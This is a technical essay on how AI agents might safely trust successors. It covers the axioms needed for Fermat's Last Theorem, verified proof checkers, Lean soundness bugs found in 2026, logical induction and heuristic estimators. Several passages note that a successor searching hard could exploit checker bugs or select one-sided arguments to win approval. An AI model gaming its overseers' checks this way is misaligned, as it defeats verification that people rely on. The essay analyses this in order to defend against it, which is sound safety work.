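Fermat's last theorem shows how far a proof's stated assumptions can exceed what the theorem needs. The theorem is also a Π⁰₁ statement: xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. McLarty distinguishes the assumptions that Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof uses "in fact", including those in the works it cites, from those needed "in principle", which no proof of the theorem can avoid.

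Wiles's proof uses universes. He said the turning point was learning that two quantities were equal because of a duality theory by Alexander Grothendieck. For the details, he cites a paper by Barry Mazur, which cites a work by Grothendieck and Jean Dieudonné. That work studies maps between collections so large that ZFC can't treat them as sets. Grothendieck made them sets by assuming universes. The published proof is about whole numbers and mostly works with structures no larger than the set of real numbers, but through these citations it formally relies on an axiom that implies Con(ZFC).

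In principle, much weaker assumptions are enough. Pierre Deligne, who used universes in some of the most important proofs in this field, told people that universes were a convenience and that ZFC could replace them. Each application needs only a few specific objects, not the whole collection they belong to. McLarty reported in 2010 that nobody had written this out in general, but that no one who had studied Wiles's proof doubted it could work in about eighth-order arithmetic. Rewriting the proof that way would be routine but would ruin its organization.

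McLarty's 2011 paper kept the organization and rebuilt Grothendieck's general tools in a theory that has classes and collections of classes and is conservative over Mac Lane's set theory. The tools then need only the strength of HOL. McLarty notes that they can't need less in full generality, because even one of the structures they study is already that strong if it contains an infinite set. *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (2023)*, a discussion of this work, concludes that Wiles's proof needs no large cardinal axiom.

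Proving Fermat's Last Theorem in PA would take new mathematics. Angus Macintyre has proposed replacing the real numbers and similar structures in the proof with finite approximations, but some steps need numerical bounds that nobody had found when McLarty wrote. Robert Solovay was much more doubtful, saying in an exchange quoted in *Proving FLT in ZF or PA* that the proof naturally belongs in third-order arithmetic and that compressing it into PA seemed "a heroic if not impossible task". If Friedman's conjecture is right, even EFA is enough. *Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics (2016)* reports that a theory weaker than EFA proves the theorem for some small even exponents, including 4, 6 and 10.

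According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026)*, the proof's main estimate uses Galois representations and bounds on Galois cohomology. Wiles's proof relies on cohomology groups of the same kind, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably doesn't need inaccessible cardinals either. Confirming this would take an analysis like McLarty's of the definitions and theorems it uses, since Lean's list of axioms can't settle the question.

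Even if a theorem can be proved without the extra strength, an agent may need that strength to find a proof. McLarty expects people to find any proof of Fermat's last theorem in a weak theory by first finding a shorter proof in a stronger one and then using general theorems to convert it. An agent whose base theory is PA would probably do best to work the same way. It could search for proofs in Lean's theory, where they are shorter and the library is larger, and act on a result only once it has a PA proof or a conservation theorem that covers it.

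## Checking a proof checker inside a formal logic

A kernel is a program, so someone can try to prove it correct. Proving in a theory T that a kernel accepts only true theorems is the same kind of task a parent faces at step 3, where it must conclude that whatever its successor proves is true. Gödel's second theorem limits both tasks, so each project to verify a kernel has to use a stronger theory than the kernel implements, add an assumption, or prove something weaker than soundness.

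### HOL Light verified twice

HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines of the programming language OCaml, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) describes an attempt to prove this logic consistent in HOL Light itself. Gödel's theorem rules out the plain result, so Harrison proved two results close to it:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
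- HOL with one added axiom about large sets proves that full HOL is consistent.

Both proofs interpret each type as a non-empty set and each term as a member of its type's set, and show that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth. Without the axiom of infinity, finite sets are enough. The basic type of individuals can have one member. The type of truth values has two members, so there are 2² = 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 2⁴ = 16 functions from those four functions to truth values. Every type built this way is finite, so a single infinite set can contain them all.

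With the axiom of infinity, the model needs a set large enough to hold the natural numbers, their power set, the power set of that, and so on. HOL can't prove that such a set exists, so Harrison's extra axiom states that some cardinal is larger than the size of the natural numbers and that 2^κ is below this cardinal whenever κ is. ZF proves that such a cardinal exists, so a parent that reasons in ZFC can trust a successor that reasons in HOL without any new assumption.

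Harrison argues that the result without the axiom of infinity is useful even though most mathematics needs infinite sets. His reason is that nearly all the implementation errors found in HOL systems involved renaming variables, and these errors produce contradictions with or without the axiom. For example, suppose a function takes a truth value called x and returns a different variable, also called x, of an unspecified type α. If the kernel replaces α with the type of truth values without renaming either variable, the two merge and the function returns its own argument.

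Early versions of HOL also had an error in the logic itself. They let users define a constant c by a formula that contained a type α, even if the type of c did not. A user could define c as "any two members of α are equal". This formula is true if α has one member and false if it has two, so true would equal false.

HOL Light might have accepted Harrison's proof only because of an error in HOL Light. Harrison thought it unlikely that an error nobody had met elsewhere would turn up in this proof, and he pointed out that HOL Light can export its proofs for Isabelle/HOL to check. His first argument is less convincing when an AI writes the proof, because a model that searches hard for anything the kernel will accept may also find the kernel's errors.

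### From the rules to machine code

Harrison's proof leaves out the rules for defining new constants and types, and it treats the kernel's code as a set of mathematical functions. OCaml at the time let programs change a string after creating it, so code outside the kernel could alter its types and terms. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions and derived a kernel in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct.

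Candle, a version of HOL Light by Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues, extends the guarantee to its machine code. Its developers proved the kernel sound in HOL4 and compiled it with CakeML's compiler. Another HOL4 proof shows that this compiler preserves the meaning of programs, so Candle's users don't have to trust the compiler, though they still have to trust HOL4 and the hardware.

These proofs also need an assumption that HOL can't prove, in this case that set theory has a model. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that Kumar showed how to turn a model of set theory in HOL into a model of HOL in HOL. On the reflection ladder, the proof is one step above the logic it verifies.

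### Milawa's chain of checkers

Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, replaces its own proof checker ten times without losing logical strength. Davis's dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009), describes eleven levels of proof checker. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps, and people establish that it is sound by reading it. Each later level accepts new kinds of steps, which make proofs shorter and faster to check. Level 11 resembles a simplified ACL2.

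Before Milawa installs a new level, it requires a proof that:

For every formula A, if the new checker accepts a proof of A, then A has a proof that Level 1 accepts.

ACL2's *MILAWA* describes how the system obtains these proofs. The final theorem prover finds the proof for Level 2 and writes it out in primitive steps for Level 1 to check, then finds the proof for Level 3 and writes it out for Level 2, and so on. The whole chain involves about 13,000 theorems, whose proofs take up 8 gigabytes.

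Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from adopting a new checker, because the required proof shows only that the new checker proves nothing new, not that what it proves is true. This is a conservation theorem, and Milawa then applies a reflection rule to the results. If Level 1's logic were inconsistent, all the later levels could be inconsistent too, even though every proof in the chain would still be correct.

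A designer could build an agent the same way. Before changing its own proof checker, the agent would have to prove that the new checker accepts only theorems of T, but not that those theorems are true. Designers who believe that T is sound could then trust every later version, and no version would need a weaker theory. However, the agent couldn't adopt a checker for a stronger theory, or hand control to a successor that makes decisions in some other way, even if the change was safe.

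Level 1 itself still has to be shown sound. *A "Self-Verifying" Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa's logic as a few propositional rules, 52 axioms about the programming language Lisp, and induction and recursion along the ordinals below ε₀. Like ACL2's logic, it is far weaker than HOL. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) used HOL4 to prove Milawa sound down to its machine code. An earlier paper with the same title describes the soundness proof for the logic as largely routine. That proof then had to be connected to the kernel, a 2,000-line Lisp program. In this case, a parent system proves a weaker successor sound, as ZF does for PA.

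### A stock of inaccessible cardinals

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a working version of the parent's reasoning in HOL4, which they describe in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015). They distinguish "outer HOL", the logic they reason in, from "inner HOL", a copy of that logic, which outer HOL describes as a mathematical object. They wanted outer HOL to prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ".

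The soundness theorem gives only part of this. It shows that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of inner HOL, but a model may interpret "number" or "safe" differently from outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds a model to fit each φ. The program copies the types and constants used in φ into the model and produces a proof that φ holds in the model exactly when it holds in outer HOL. Combined with the soundness theorem, this proof gives the reflection principle for that φ. When φ is false, the principle amounts to a proof that inner HOL doesn't prove φ.

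The model needs a large enough universe of sets, so the result assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which is more than a model of HOL requires. Inner HOL lacks this assumption, so a successor that reasons in inner HOL can't use the same principle to approve its own successor. For inner HOL to assume n inaccessible cardinals, outer HOL has to assume n + 1.

Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. The simplest safe design requires a proof that the new version behaves well until its next replacement, and a check that the code for replacement has not changed. The designers then need to justify that code only once. A more flexible design also allows changes to the replacement code. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let L(t) be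 an assumption that supplies t nested inaccessible cardinals. The system may install v only with a proof in inner HOL of:

For every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v).

Suppose the designers have checked that the first version, v₀, behaves safely until it is replaced. The rest of the argument runs:

1. Assume L(t + 1). It gives outer HOL a model of inner HOL in which L(t) is true.
2. Suppose v₀ installs v. Then inner HOL proves "for every t, if L(t), then Safe(t, v)", so Safe(t, v) is true in the model.
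3. By the match between the model and outer HOL, Safe(t, v) is true.
4. So v₀ behaves safely until the update, and v behaves safely for t updates after it. This gives Safe(t + 1, v₀).

Version v can use the same argument to approve its own replacement. The increase from L(t) to L(t + 1) matches the extra update, so every version can use the same rule and theory. This is the idea behind PA_κ, with the number of inaccessible cardinals in place of κ.

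To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the designers must assume L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar obtain this from a Mahlo cardinal, but they note that this assumption is much stronger than necessary. An inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it is enough. Designers who accept only Lean's theory, which supplies any fixed number of inaccessible cardinals, could justify a million updates this way but not an unlimited number.

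The HOL version relies on strong set-theoretic assumptions about cardinals, even when the claim being proved is only about a file. PA_κ gives a similar guarantee for arithmetical goals and is conservative over PA. The HOL version needs the cardinals because it covers almost any statement that HOL can express, including statements about real numbers and infinite sets. Fallenstein and Kumar planned to apply their tools to a self-modifying system and to compare their approach with Milawa's. Their semantic test could accept a checker that Milawa's test would reject for proving new truths.

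### Lean4Lean

Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a complete checker for Lean 4 proofs, written in Lean. On a laptop, it checked Mathlib and its dependencies in 59 minutes, while the official C++ kernel took 45. Carneiro is also proving that the program follows an abstract statement of Lean's typing rules. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because a program can follow a set of rules correctly even if the rules lead to a contradiction.

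Carneiro explains that proving that a checker like Lean4Lean always halts generally requires assumptions about as strong as the theory it checks. For Lean, the claim would also be false, because its type theory allows some computations that never end. Lean4Lean therefore gives up after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions, a limit high enough for all of Mathlib.

In the published account, the proof covers the main body of the checker, including the functions that work out an expression's type and decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. It does not cover inductive types or the function that adds new definitions and theorems to the library. It also relies on unproved conjectures about the typing rules, such as the conjecture that an expression has essentially only one type. So if those conjectures are true, the proof supports Lean4Lean as a checker for a fixed library. MetaRocq,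 a similar project for Rocq, has proved more about its checker, but its soundness proof assumes that computations in Rocq's theory always end.

Carneiro's unfinished proof has exposed a serious error in Lean. To save time, Lean stores a number with each expression to show whether the expression contains variables that have not yet been given a value. The number had a size limit, and when a calculation exceeded it, Lean printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". An expression with about 17 million nested steps could therefore contain a variable that Lean failed to detect. This made it possible to prove that two different universes are equal, and hence to prove anything.

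Ordinary tests would probably not have included such an expression. Carneiro found the error by trying to prove a shortcut in the code correct and working backwards from the failure. Lean now crashes in this situation instead of continuing. But Lean4Lean's proof still assumes something about the stored number that is false as written, although the program can never reach a case where the assumption fails.

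| Project | Result | Theory used for the proof | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison, first proof | HOL without infinity is consistent | HOL | none |
| Harrison, second proof | HOL without its rules for definitions is consistent | HOL | a larger universe of sets, which ZF provides |
| Kumar and colleagues; Candle | HOL with definitions is sound, and so is a working kernel | HOL | a model of set theory |
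| Milawa, Levels 2 to 11 | each checker accepts only what Level 1 can prove | Milawa's own logic | none |
| Davis and Myreen | Milawa is sound down to its machine code | HOL | none |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | if HOL proves φ, then φ, for almost any chosen φ | HOL | an inaccessible cardinal, and one more for each further update |
| Lean4Lean | the main functions follow Lean's typing rules | Lean | conjectures about those rules |

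### Errors in code and errors in axioms

In the summer of 2026, several people found ways to make Lean accept false theorems. The release note for Lean 4.32.1 (July 22, 2026) describes a kernel error that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit the error only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The error did not affect people who used Comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

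The next error was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar, who co-authored the work on HOL, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. The kernel had failed to check part of certain complicated type definitions. According to the release note for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), this error could get past Comparator too.

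Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, then wrote a post-mortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. De Moura concludes, "This is an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory." The kernel lacked a check that should have caught an ill-typed expression. The fix added that check and did not change Lean's axioms, and the bug is no evidence against inaccessible cardinals.

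The notes for Lean's August release list these two fixes among several to the kernel, and say that some of the other errors could also get past Comparator unless users ran a separate checker as well. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported a short false proof that Lean displayed as correct. The security company was using GPT-5.6 to review code when it found the fault, which was outside the kernel, in a low-level function for handling text. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have also found soundness errors in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

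For an agent, a kernel error can be as bad as an inconsistent theory. Either one can lead the agent to accept a proof of Safe(c) for a script c that opens the valve. Restricting the agent to Π⁰₁ goals doesn't help, because that protection depends on the theory being consistent and the kernel accepting only real proofs. Such an error could also go unnoticed, as in the Collatz case. No calculation can refute the claim that some number never reaches 1, so an agent that believed the disproof would never see evidence against it.

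Bugs in the checker's code seem to be a greater risk than a contradiction in its theory. People found several ways to make Lean accept invalid proofs in one summer, while nobody has found a contradiction in ZFC in about a century. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people were using capable AI models to look for errors in code, and may have put much less effort into searching for contradictions in set theory. Even so, replacing Lean's theory with PA but keeping an equally complicated kernel addresses the smaller risk.

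Soundness errors appeared in Lean after its kernel became more complicated, though its logical strength hardly changed. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness error in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 has nearly the same theory, but its kernel gained built-in arithmetic for large numbers, nested inductive types and other features, mainly for speed. The error behind the Collatz disproof was in the code for nested inductive types. Lean 3's clean record may overstate how reliable it was, because no AI models were searching it for errors.

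Strength and simplicity are separate properties of a theory, and a designer can look for both. HOL can prove far more than Milawa's logic can, yet HOL Light's kernel is about a fifth the size of Milawa's. A small kernel is easier to read and to verify, and the projects above suggest that verifying one is practical.

### What independent checkers add

The usual protection against kernel errors is to check each proof with a second program written by different people. An error then does no harm unless the second program accepts the same false proof. Chris Bailey's nanoda, a Lean checker written in Rust, does not contain the error that Kumar's disproof exploited. A week-old version of nanoda still accepted the disproof because of an unrelated error, which Jeremy Chen had reported and the developers had just fixed. The old version wrongly accepted the part of the disproof that the official kernel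 never inspected.

Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both errors were discovered at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

De Moura's post-mortem argues that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate errors, but that users must keep both programs up to date. This is reasonable for honest mistakes. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a million, and their errors were unrelated, both would accept about one in a trillion. The calculation fails for a successor that searches hard for proofs, because it has to find only one error in each checker and a way to trigger both in the same proof, as Kumar's disproof did.

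Checkers can also share errors. Lean4Lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied the kernel's method for handling inductive types. Carneiro kept the two programs similar on purpose, so that proofs about Lean4Lean would also be evidence about the kernel, and reports that they share most of the errors and oddities found so far. A close copy is therefore useful for verifying the kernel but does little to catch its errors. Lean's developers plan to support more independent checkers, and Lean's public test bench already tests each checker on small valid and invalid examples.

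A checker with a complete soundness proof offers stronger protection because the proof covers inputs that nobody thought to test, but it covers only the program it describes. Harrison concedes that there is no fully satisfactory answer to someone who doubts the programming language, compiler, operating system or hardware. Candle and Milawa reduce the number of these components that users must trust, but users must still trust the processor.

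Even a perfect checker would not detect a mismatch between a formal statement and what the designers meant. In the plant, a proof of Safe(c) does not show that c is actually safe if the formal description of the valve is wrong. Adding more Lean checkers would not reveal a contradiction in Lean's theory either, since they all implement the same rules. Checking HOL Light's exported proofs in Isabelle/HOL is a stricter test of the code, but it still relies on a similar logic.

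This gives designers a practical reason to prefer a weak theory for the most important claims. Every stronger theory can reproduce a proof in PA, so once someone has translated the proof, designers can check it in ACL2, HOL Light, Metamath and Lean, whose kernels have little in common. The agent could require several of these systems to accept the proof before it runs a script that could open the valve. Far fewer systems can check a proof that needs inaccessible cardinals.

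## Using probability where proof runs out

Choosing a base theory matters most for an agent that acts only on proofs, but capable AI systems act on what seems likely. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that AI advanced by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that demanding certainty makes an agent too inefficient to be intelligent. Hibbard adds that the certainty is an illusion, because any proof about the physical world rests on assumptions about which environments are likely and whether the agent's memory is reliable. For example, a proof that a script never sends the open signal doesn't show that a corroded valve will stay shut.

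Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, has also lost interest in the approach to tiling based on Löb's theorem. Demski thinks results about probability can be strong enough, and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have the agent prove every action safe. The designers would then do the proving instead of the agent, but they would still need a theory to prove things in.

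### Reasoning about a finite universe

Hibbard also argues that agents can avoid Gödel's theorems because the universe is finite. By one physical estimate, the universe can take at most 2^(10^124) states over the next trillion years. In a theory about finitely many objects, "for every x" is a long list of claims joined by "and", so a program can in principle decide every statement. Such a theory is consistent, but it can't express Con(T), because Con(T) is about infinitely many possible proofs.

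No agent could write out a list of 2^(10^124) claims. Hibbard accepts this and suggests using equations and procedures as shorthand, which designers would verify as they would any other algorithm. But proving that a procedure gives the right answer in every case requires induction or something like it. The designers would therefore need a theory such as EFA or PRA, and so would an agent that had to verify its successor's procedures.

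### A system that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities

Probability helps more directly with self-reference. Tarski's theorem stops a theory from defining truth for its own language, but in 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system can come close if it assigns probabilities to sentences and has a symbol for those same probabilities. Write P(A) for the probability the system assigns to A, and Pr(A) for the symbol in its own language. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

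If a < P(A) < b, then P(a < Pr(A) < b) = 1.

So if the system assigns A a probability between 20% and 40%, it is certain that it does. Now let G be the sentence "you assign me less than 30%", so that G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 0.3:

1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3. Then the system is certain that Pr(G) < 0.3. That is what G asserts, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3. Then the system is certain that Pr(G) > 0.3, which makes G false, so P(G) = 0. This is also a contradiction.
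3. So P(G) is exactly 0.3.

The third case is consistent because the intervals in the principle exclude their endpoints. The system is certain that Pr(G) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and in any narrower interval around 0.3, but the principle doesn't settle whether Pr(G) is below 0.3. The system gives a 30% chance that it is and a 70% chance that it is 0.3 or above. If the intervals included their endpoints, the system would be certain that Pr(G) is at least 0.3, and the contradiction would return.

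The system therefore represents its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness. Christiano and colleagues proved that such probabilities exist, but no program can compute them. These probabilities are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the theory refutes, so a program that computed them even roughly could tell the theorems from the refuted sentences. No program can do that for a consistent theory with enough arithmetic.

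### Learning to trust a stronger theory

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. A logical inductor revises its probabilities each day while a slow process lists the theorems of a base theory. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

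An inductor whose base theory is PA can come to trust ZFC. The theorem covers any consistent theory T whose axioms a program can list, and any computable function f. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to

"T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols"

tends to 1 as n increases. The function f can grow as fast as the Ackermann function or faster. The proof comes down to a trading strategy:

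1. If T is consistent, PA proves this sentence for each n, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check.
2. Suppose the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until PA's proof appeared, collect $1 and start again.
3. Each purchase would earn at least a cent, and the trader would never risk more than the price of one share.
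4. The strategy needs little computing power, because the sentence is short even when f(n) is enormous. No such trader can exist, so the price eventually stays at 99 cents or more. The same argument works for any price below $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this result is unimpressive on its own, since a program that classified every theory as consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well. But that program would misclassify inconsistent theories for a long time. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories, the inductor's probability on day n that the nth theory is inconsistent also tends to 1, even when the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day n.

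Suppose a script in the plant searches for a contradiction in ZFC and opens the valve if it finds one. An agent that acts only on proofs in PA can't approve this script for unlimited use, because PA doesn't prove Con(ZFC). If ZFC is consistent, then for any computable function f, a logical inductor over PA learns that the script won't open the valve within f(n) steps. For most practical purposes, this is what the designers wanted from a stronger theory.

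### What the inductor never learns

The inductor does not become certain that the script will *never* open the valve. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the sentence's probability settles strictly between 0 and 1. It can't fall to 0 because a trader could exploit that. Starting with $1, the trader would spend 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect more and more shares, and PA would never rule out that they all pay $1. Since PA can't refute "ZFC is inconsistent", the inductor always keeps some probability on it, but expects any contradiction to turn up too late to matter.

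Every handover depends on the same fact about ZFC, so this remaining doubt doesn't grow with each one, unlike the independent risks that worried Yudkowsky.

Logical induction also guarantees nothing about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you replace all of a logical inductor's probabilities on day 23 with 0, the result is still a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days, so a controller could satisfy every theorem about logical inductors and still be wrong about everything for its first ten years. The inductor Garrabrant and colleagues construct also learns very slowly, and they call it "ultimately impractical".

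### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor has something like the trust in a successor that Löb's theorem rules out for a proof-based agent. Roughly, if it expects to assign A at least 90% on some later day, it already assigns A about 90% or more today. If it didn't, a trader could buy shares in A today and sell them at a profit on that day. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the inductor's strong trust in its own reasoning process.

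That trust covers later days that a program can name in advance, but it doesn't automatically extend to the inductor's final beliefs. In *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, Garrabrant (2016) considers an inductor over PA that sets every probability to 0 forever if it finds a contradiction in PA. This never happens if PA is consistent, but the rule lets PA prove that each probability settles on a final value. The inductor becomes certain that 0 = 0, but its estimate of the final probability it will give to 0 = 0 only approaches its probability that PA is consistent, which stays below 1. Garrabrant asked whether another design avoids this. A commenter proposed one, then found an error in the argument for it.

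### Successors that maximize expected utility

Logical induction is about beliefs, and an agent also has to choose actions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study an updateless agent, which judges its response to each possible observation by its original beliefs. Suppose the parent can either leave its successor free to choose the heater setting when alarm 7 sounds, or take a self-modifying action that fixes the setting now. As *Tiling Without Omniscience* restates their theorem, no self-modifying action has higher expected utility than the best ordinary action. The argument compares the two options:

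1. Fixing the setting now is worth the same as taking some ordinary action now and having the successor choose that setting later. (The environment rewards what the agent does, not how it came to do it.)
2. That combination is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action and a setting.
3. The parent expects to do at least as well by taking its best ordinary action while the successor uses whichever setting belongs to the best combination.
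4. That setting is also the one that looks best when the successor considers its own choice alone.
5. The parent knows that the successor will choose what looks best, so the value in step 3 is just the value of leaving the successor free.

Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 are assumptions. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call the one in step 3 "Faith in Joint Argmax", where "argmax" means the option with the highest value. It serves the same purpose as a proof-based parent's assumption that whatever the successor proves is true. The parent must believe that the successor's calculation, whose result the parent may not know, will turn out at least as well as any setting the parent could name.

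An agent that knew every logical fact would know which setting the calculation picks, so step 3 would hold automatically. The original theorem assumes such an agent, but a parent like that could foresee everything its successor would do and would hardly need to trust it. *Tiling Without Omniscience* therefore lets the agent make mistakes. If the assumption in step 3 is wrong by at most ε, the parent's preference for modifying its successor is also at most ε, because the later steps don't magnify the error. If the agent keeps testing its estimates against the rewards it receives, the average error over all rounds tends to 0.

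An agent's average number of errors per round can tend to 0 even if it keeps making errors forever. An agent that errs in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes six errors in the first million rounds, an average of 0.000006 per round. A small average therefore gives little assurance of safety if each error opens the valve.

The main version of the new result also assumes that the parent's choice carries no information about the successor's. Suppose ordinary action A is worth 0.9 if the successor makes a good choice and 0.2 if it makes a bad one, while action B is worth 0.8 and 0.1. A is better in both cases. But if choosing A is a sure sign that the successor will make the bad choice, and choosing B a sure sign that it will make the good one, then A has an expected value of 0.2 and B has 0.8.

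The agent doesn't need this assumption if it tries every combination of ordinary actions and later responses infinitely often, though more and more rarely. That might be reasonable for heater settings, but if a combination opens the valve, the agent would have to keep opening it. The results also require the parent and successor to use the same probabilities. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens when the successor forms its own, as a newly built AI presumably would.

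### Arguments that fall short of proof

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a statement they can't prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* proposes a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, which further arguments can change. By default, the estimator treats two facts as unrelated until an argument connects them. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if we treat the primality of N and N + 2 as unrelated, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². Adding up these probabilities suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes.

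Löb's theorem may not apply to such an estimator. The estimator could trust itself in the sense that learning "there is a good argument for A" raises its estimate for A, even before it sees the argument. It would do this without giving high probability to the conditional "if there is a good argument for A, then A", which is the form that Löb's theorem needs. If it also accepted ZFC's axioms, it might reason as follows:

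1. ZFC proves that, for every finite set of its axioms, ZFC proves that set consistent.
2. The estimator treats the existence of these proofs as persuasive, so it considers each finite set almost surely consistent.
3. There are only countably many finite sets of axioms, so almost surely all of them are consistent. Then ZFC is consistent too.

This is close to the step Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, from every instance to the general claim. But Christiano and his co-authors on that paper, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, call this discussion speculative and know of no estimator with all the basic properties they want. A simple heuristic also suggests the opposite conclusion, that ZFC is inconsistent. There are infinitely many possible proofs in ZFC, and if each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, one almost surely would.

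Heuristic estimates can assign probability 1 to a false statement. The same style of reasoning gives probability 1 that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The estimate fails because any solution would generate others, so different cases are not independent. A successor that wanted its parent's approval could also select true arguments that all push the estimate in one direction. If the successor instead offers valid proofs in a sound theory, their conclusions are true no matter how it chose them.

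### Where the base theory still matters

A logical inductor eventually becomes certain of every theorem of its base theory, including false ones. Over PA + ¬Con(PA), it would become certain that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed. It would also learn not to expect success within any computable number of steps, so it would keep predicting a later success that never comes. The base theory therefore needs to be sound for the claims that matter, as it does for a proof-based agent.

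The strength of the base theory matters less for a logical inductor than for a proof-based agent. A designer who doubts ZFC can start the inductor with PA and let it learn how far to trust ZFC. The inductor can also treat a stronger axiom as a hypothesis. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its probabilities conditional on a sentence B form a logical inductor for the base theory with B added. An agent whose inductor starts with PA could therefore estimate how likely a script is to be safe if Con(ZFC) holds, without adding Con(ZFC) to its axioms.

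Logical strength still matters for a claim that must hold without exception. An inductor's probability that the valve never opens tends to 1 only if its base theory proves that claim. Suppose that one opening would do as much harm as losing a million days of production. If the probability settles at 99.9%, the expected loss is still 1,000 days. Only a proof would bring that loss to 0, and a stronger theory proves more scripts safe.

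The limit that Moser and colleagues proved for gates on self-improvement also applies to gates that use probability. A gate that accepts any update with an estimated 99% chance of being an improvement is still a program that always reaches a verdict, so it must misjudge some updates. Unlike a gate that requires proofs in a sound theory, it can also accept bad updates.

Designers can combine probability and proof. Hibbard points out that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may use an ordinary policy of maximizing expected utility while it searches for a proof, and needs the proof only to rewrite itself. A plant controller could likewise use probability to set the heater, but require a proof before it runs any script that could open the valve.
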